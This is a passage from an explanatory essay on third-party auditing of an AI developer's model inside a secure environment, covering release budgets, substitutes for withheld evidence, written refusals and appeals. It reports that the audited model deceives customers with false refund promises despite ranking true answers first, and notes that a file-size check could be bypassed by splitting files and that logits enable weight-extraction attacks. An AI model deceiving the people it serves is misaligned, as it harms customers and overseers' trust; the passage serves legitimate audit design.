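| 230 activation vectors from the previous version of the model | Another auditor | Public texts | 230 | 230 |
| First steering vector | This auditor | 400 customers | 1 | 231 |
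| Probe | This auditor | The same 400 customers | 1 | 232 |
| Corrected steering vector | This auditor | 390 of those customers | 1 | 233 |
| 200 activation vectors (requested) | This auditor | Test prompts | 200 | 433 |

The proposed limit is 409 positions. The request would pass on its own, but together with the earlier releases it exceeds the limit by 24, so the auditor can receive only 176 more positions. They choose 175 of the vectors at random to keep the sample representative, and use the last position for the feature page.

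This way of counting is cautious, because these vectors are only the inputs to the next layer. But a later auditor might ask for the matching outputs, when it would be too late to withdraw the inputs.

If auditors share one limit, the first can use up most of it, and a developer might be generous to an auditor it likes so that little remains for a stricter one. It would be fairer to agree on each auditor's allowance before anyone starts work. Auditors can also use fewer positions by doing more of their analysis on site. If this auditor only wants to know whether deceptive prompts form a separate group, it would need only a few average distances between groups of vectors.

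The ledger has to record which customers' data went into each output, because otherwise the checker could not have noticed that the two steering vectors differed by one person. The ledger is therefore confidential too. An auditor whose request fails should learn how many positions remain but does not need to know who used the others.

### The heat map, the feature page and the logits

The heat map shows a customer's 500-token conversation in eight shades, with the darkest on a promise of a refund that the shop would never pay. If the checker's software calculates the map and draws the image, releasing the image does not risk disclosing the weights. But the checker refuses to release it because it shows the whole conversation, which the auditor may read on site but not take away.

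The auditor can replace the map with a count. They calculate maps on site for all 494 conversations in which the model deceived the customer, and find the highest score falls on a false promise of a refund in 351 of them, or 71%. Those 351 conversations came from 104 customers, so the percentage easily passes the threshold. The percentage is also better evidence than a single map, which a sceptical reader could suspect the auditor of picking because it was striking. A regulator with permission to read the conversation could still view the original map inside the environment.

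The feature page describes a feature that responds to promises of refunds. It has four parts, and the checker decides on each separately:

- The firing rate comes from 1,840 tokens in the conversations of 61 customers. The largest customer accounts for 7% of the total activation, so the rate passes.
- The direction also passes, because the auditor trained the autoencoder only on public conversations. It uses the last of the 409 positions.
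- The label, which a language model wrote after reading customers' conversations, mentions a service that the shop has not launched yet. The auditor has the model write a new label from public examples.
- The 20 top texts are customers' own words, so the checker refuses them. The auditor finds public conversations on which the feature reaches 85% of its maximum strength, and uses those instead.

If the auditor had taken the examples from the secret test prompts, the developer's checker should not have read them. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes running an open-source language model inside an enclave, where outsiders can confirm which program is running. Such a model could search the examples for the developer's secrets and report only whether it found any.

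The last request is for the full next-token logits after each of the 4,200 public questions. The questions are harmless, but the number of logit vectors exceeds the model's hidden size, so a reader could repeat Carlini and colleagues' attack to recover the hidden size and information about the output matrix.

The auditor wanted to use the logits to show that the model can identify the true answer when it deceives people. Instead of the 420 million numbers, the auditor could report that, for 31% of the questions, the model ranked the true answer first when asked directly but gave a customer a false one.

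### Approving by file size

Approving small files automatically and examining only large ones would let the customer's conversation out without review. At 16 bits per number, the logits take up 840 MB, the 200 vectors 1.6 MB and a steering vector 8 KB. The text of the conversation takes up about 2 KB. A limit of 10 MB per file would stop the logits and approve the other three, and the auditor could get the logits through as well by splitting them into 84 files.

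A size limit still helps protect against theft. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* compares limited bandwidth to a robot too weak to injure anyone, because a slow cable cannot carry away a large amount of data even if every other protection fails. According to MINT Lab, Apollo Research has suggested slow connections for a similar reason, since some evaluators need a model's written reasoning in bulk. The limit should apply to the running total in the ledger, and a file that fits within it should still go through the other checks.

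### Written reasons and appeals

The checker has changed, restricted or refused all eight requests. Each decision has a reason, but the checker works for the developer, and the audit has found that the developer's model deceives customers. Without the substitutes, the public report would make a serious accusation with hardly any evidence. The developer could then dismiss the finding as unsupported, even though it had withheld the evidence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, and a refusal can impede it even when the auditor had all the access they needed.

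Under one proposal, the checker must explain every refusal in writing. The checker would name the secret at risk, the recipient, the rule and the numbers behind the decision, and the nearest version the checker would approve. The auditor would add which finding the refusal affects. For the 200 vectors, the checker would write that the limit is 409 positions, that earlier releases have used 233, and that the auditor can have 176 more. The auditor could check this arithmetic, which would not be possible if the checker wrote only "commercially sensitive".

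An auditor who disagrees should be able to appeal to someone outside both organisations. This reviewer would work inside the environment, with access to the refused file, the ledger and any attack the checker ran. They could order the file's release, order a substitute or uphold the refusal. If they uphold it, they should state publicly whether the withheld evidence supports the finding. Readers would then know that an independent person had seen the customer's conversation.

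Signed results could help readers trust the substitutes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs safety tests in an enclave and publishes the results in a public registry, with proof of which code produced them. Similar proof for the 71% figure could let a reader confirm that the agreed program had calculated it, but the reader would still have to trust the auditor's judgement about which promises were false.

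The reviewer has to be paid, and the developer is the obvious source of money. MINT Lab reports that Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested funding audits in general through either an industry-wide pool or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Either arrangement would also suit appeals.

Written reasons also make it possible to look for a pattern in refusals. Suppose a developer refuses 2 of 20 requests that support favourable findings and 9 of 20 that support unfavourable ones. If the refusals had nothing to do with the findings, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur only about 1.5% of the time. That would justify a closer look but would not prove bad faith, because reporting a serious fault usually requires more detailed evidence than reporting that there is none, and detailed evidence is more often disclosive.

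An appeal also needs a deadline, such as ten working days, or a developer could delay a damaging report by refusing a file. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the auditor should be free to publish the finding and explain that the evidence is under appeal. The file itself should stay inside until the reviewer decides, because the auditor cannot take it back once it is published.
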